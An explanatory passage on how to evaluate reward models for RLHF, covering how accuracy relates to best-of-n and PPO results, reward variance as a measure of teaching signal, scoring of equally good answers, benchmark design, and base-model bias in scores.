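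Two reward models can also perform about equally well when choosing among fewer answers but differ when choosing among more. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick from up to 32 answers by Claude 3 Haiku to questions with checkable answers. At the number of answers that gave the best result on each test, InternLM2-7B picked a correct one 56.5% of the time and Athene-RM-8B 56.0%. With all 32 answers, InternLM2-7B fell to 46.2% and Athene-RM-8B only to 53.1%. On answers from Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-7B fell much less, from 60.8% to 58.1%, so the size of the drop also depends on which chat model wrote the answers.

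### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the chat model's own answers to a prompt. If these scores are nearly equal, training gets almost no signal about which answers to make more likely.

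Suppose a chat model is equally likely to give any of three answers to a prompt. The first reward model below ranks them perfectly. The second gets the order of the two good answers wrong, so it orders only two of the three pairs correctly.

| Answer | True quality | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

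In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, where each answer has its own adjustable weight and there is no KL penalty, average quality at first rises at a rate proportional to the covariance between quality and reward. The covariance is 0.0033 for the accurate reward model and 0.199 for the less accurate one, so quality starts to rise about 60 times as fast with the less accurate one. Training with that model makes the chat model less likely to give answer C, and this accounts for most of the gain. With enough training, the chat model would end up giving answer A under the accurate reward model and answer B, which is slightly worse, under the other.

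Multiplying all the first reward model's scores by 50 would remove most of its disadvantage, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them in their experiments. Rescaling does not fix a reward model that spreads its scores widely over answers in general but gives nearly equal scores to the ones this chat model writes.

They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit rises by a factor of 10. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, and that the best reward model for one chat model may not be the best for another. The last two proofs assume a separate weight for each answer, as in the example, and all three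 assume exact gradients. They report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory.

This helps to explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results in both Wen and colleagues' experiments and RewardBench 2. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so how close they are doesn't matter. Low variance could also explain why the Llama-based reward models improved the Tulu chat model so little, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

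Low variance also slows the harm from a bad reward model. A developer who chooses a reward model only for its high variance could get one that quickly moves the chat model in the wrong direction.

### Answers of equal quality

Most accuracy tests leave out pairs in which both answers are equally good, so they can't show whether a reward model gives such answers similar scores. RewardBench 2 checks this with 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores all the correct answers above all the wrong ones and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

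Reward models with similar overall scores differ widely on this part. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 75.5 overall and 67.4 on these questions, while a Llama-based 70B reward model by Malik and colleagues scored 76.1 overall and 88.3 on them.

If a reward model gives "red" a score of 3 and "green" a score of 1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose "red" 88% of the time, although neither answer is better. RLHF would then train the chat model to say "red" nearly always. Such arbitrary preferences harm comparisons between models mainly when they favour particular models, as in JuStRank.

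A reward model can also look better than an MT-Bench judge at telling answers apart because it arbitrarily prefers one of two equally good answers, while the judge often gives both the same grade.

### Designing a more useful test

Wen and colleagues also compared ways of building the accuracy test. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, pairing excellent answers with middling ones worked better, probably because training moves the chat model towards answers that score highly. A test that pairs good answers with obvious failures is a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave late in training.

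More answers per prompt also made accuracy a better predictor, even when the total number of answers or the labelling budget stayed the same. This supports the formats of the newer benchmarks. Most of RewardBench 2 has four answers per prompt, and the checkable part of PPE has 32.

Which model had written the answers mattered less. When the test used only answers from the chat model that the team later trained, instead of RewardBench's original answers, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose slightly from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Although mixed, these results are some evidence that a test doesn't have to use the chat model's own answers.

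Test accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when the test prompts covered the same subject. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in maths, while accuracy in the other categories correlated at 0.34 at most. Under PPO, the correlation for maths was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others.

### How far accuracy can order good reward models

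The studies agree that very low accuracy is a warning sign. In RewardBench 2, the three reward models trained on flipped labels had the lowest scores and gave worse PPO results than all nine matched models. The original RewardBench also separates the two groups: the flipped-label models scored at most 67.9, and the matched models at least 76.2.

The PPE results and those of Malik and colleagues differ on whether test accuracy helps in choosing among good reward models. In PPE, accuracy on human votes gave a useful, if rough, ranking. When Malik and colleagues applied the same test to their own reward models, accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the PPO results of the nine good, matched models. The test also failed to identify one of the bad models, which was right on 62.2% of the human votes, a higher accuracy than four of the nine good models had.

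The studies disagree partly because their reward models differed. The nine in PPE came from several developers and varied in size and training data, whereas the nine matched ones in RewardBench 2 were closely related. The studies also measured different outcomes, and Arena voters may notice differences in style that don't show up in an average over nine tasks. With so few reward models in each study, chance could account for much of the remaining disagreement. A developer can reasonably use accuracy to draw up a shortlist, but a difference of a few points between shortlisted models is weak evidence that one is better, and only trial training runs can show which works best.

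### Good teachers and good measuring instruments

These experiments mostly test reward models by the quality of the chat models they help to train. A developer who wants to replace MT-Bench needs a reward model whose average scores rank chat models correctly. LMArena's post about PPE, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, suggests that accuracy may be the better guide for training and Spearman correlation for evaluation.

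Skywork-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models in PPE, and the chat model trained with it was no better than the original. But Skywork-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 leading models better than the other eight reward models did, with a correlation close to the 0.96 of a GPT-4o judge. Its Kendall correlation was 0.84, which means it put about 15 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order. The chat model trained with InternLM2-7B was much better, but InternLM2-7B put about 41 pairs in the wrong order.

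Across the nine reward models, accuracy on single votes and ranking quality correlate at only about 0.19. A reward model used to train a chat model has to recognise the best of several answers from that model, whereas when a reward model is used to score chat models, its mistakes on single answers can cancel out. The Athene models did well at both, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between the two.

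The base model a reward model is built on can also bias its scores. Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score answers from eight chat models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked answers from its own base model or family somewhat higher than the other groups did, even among reward models with the same training data. This bias could distort a comparison between a Llama and a Qwen chat model, though it matters less when comparing checkpoints of one model.

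PPE's ranking test is therefore more relevant than accuracy to replacing MT-Bench, but it covers 20 finished models from many developers and gives little evidence about closely related ones. The nine chat models that Frick and colleagues trained would make a harder and more useful test, because they all started from the same model and already have human votes. A reward model would have to score their answers to the same prompts and rank the nine models as the voters did, including any trained with that reward model's scores.
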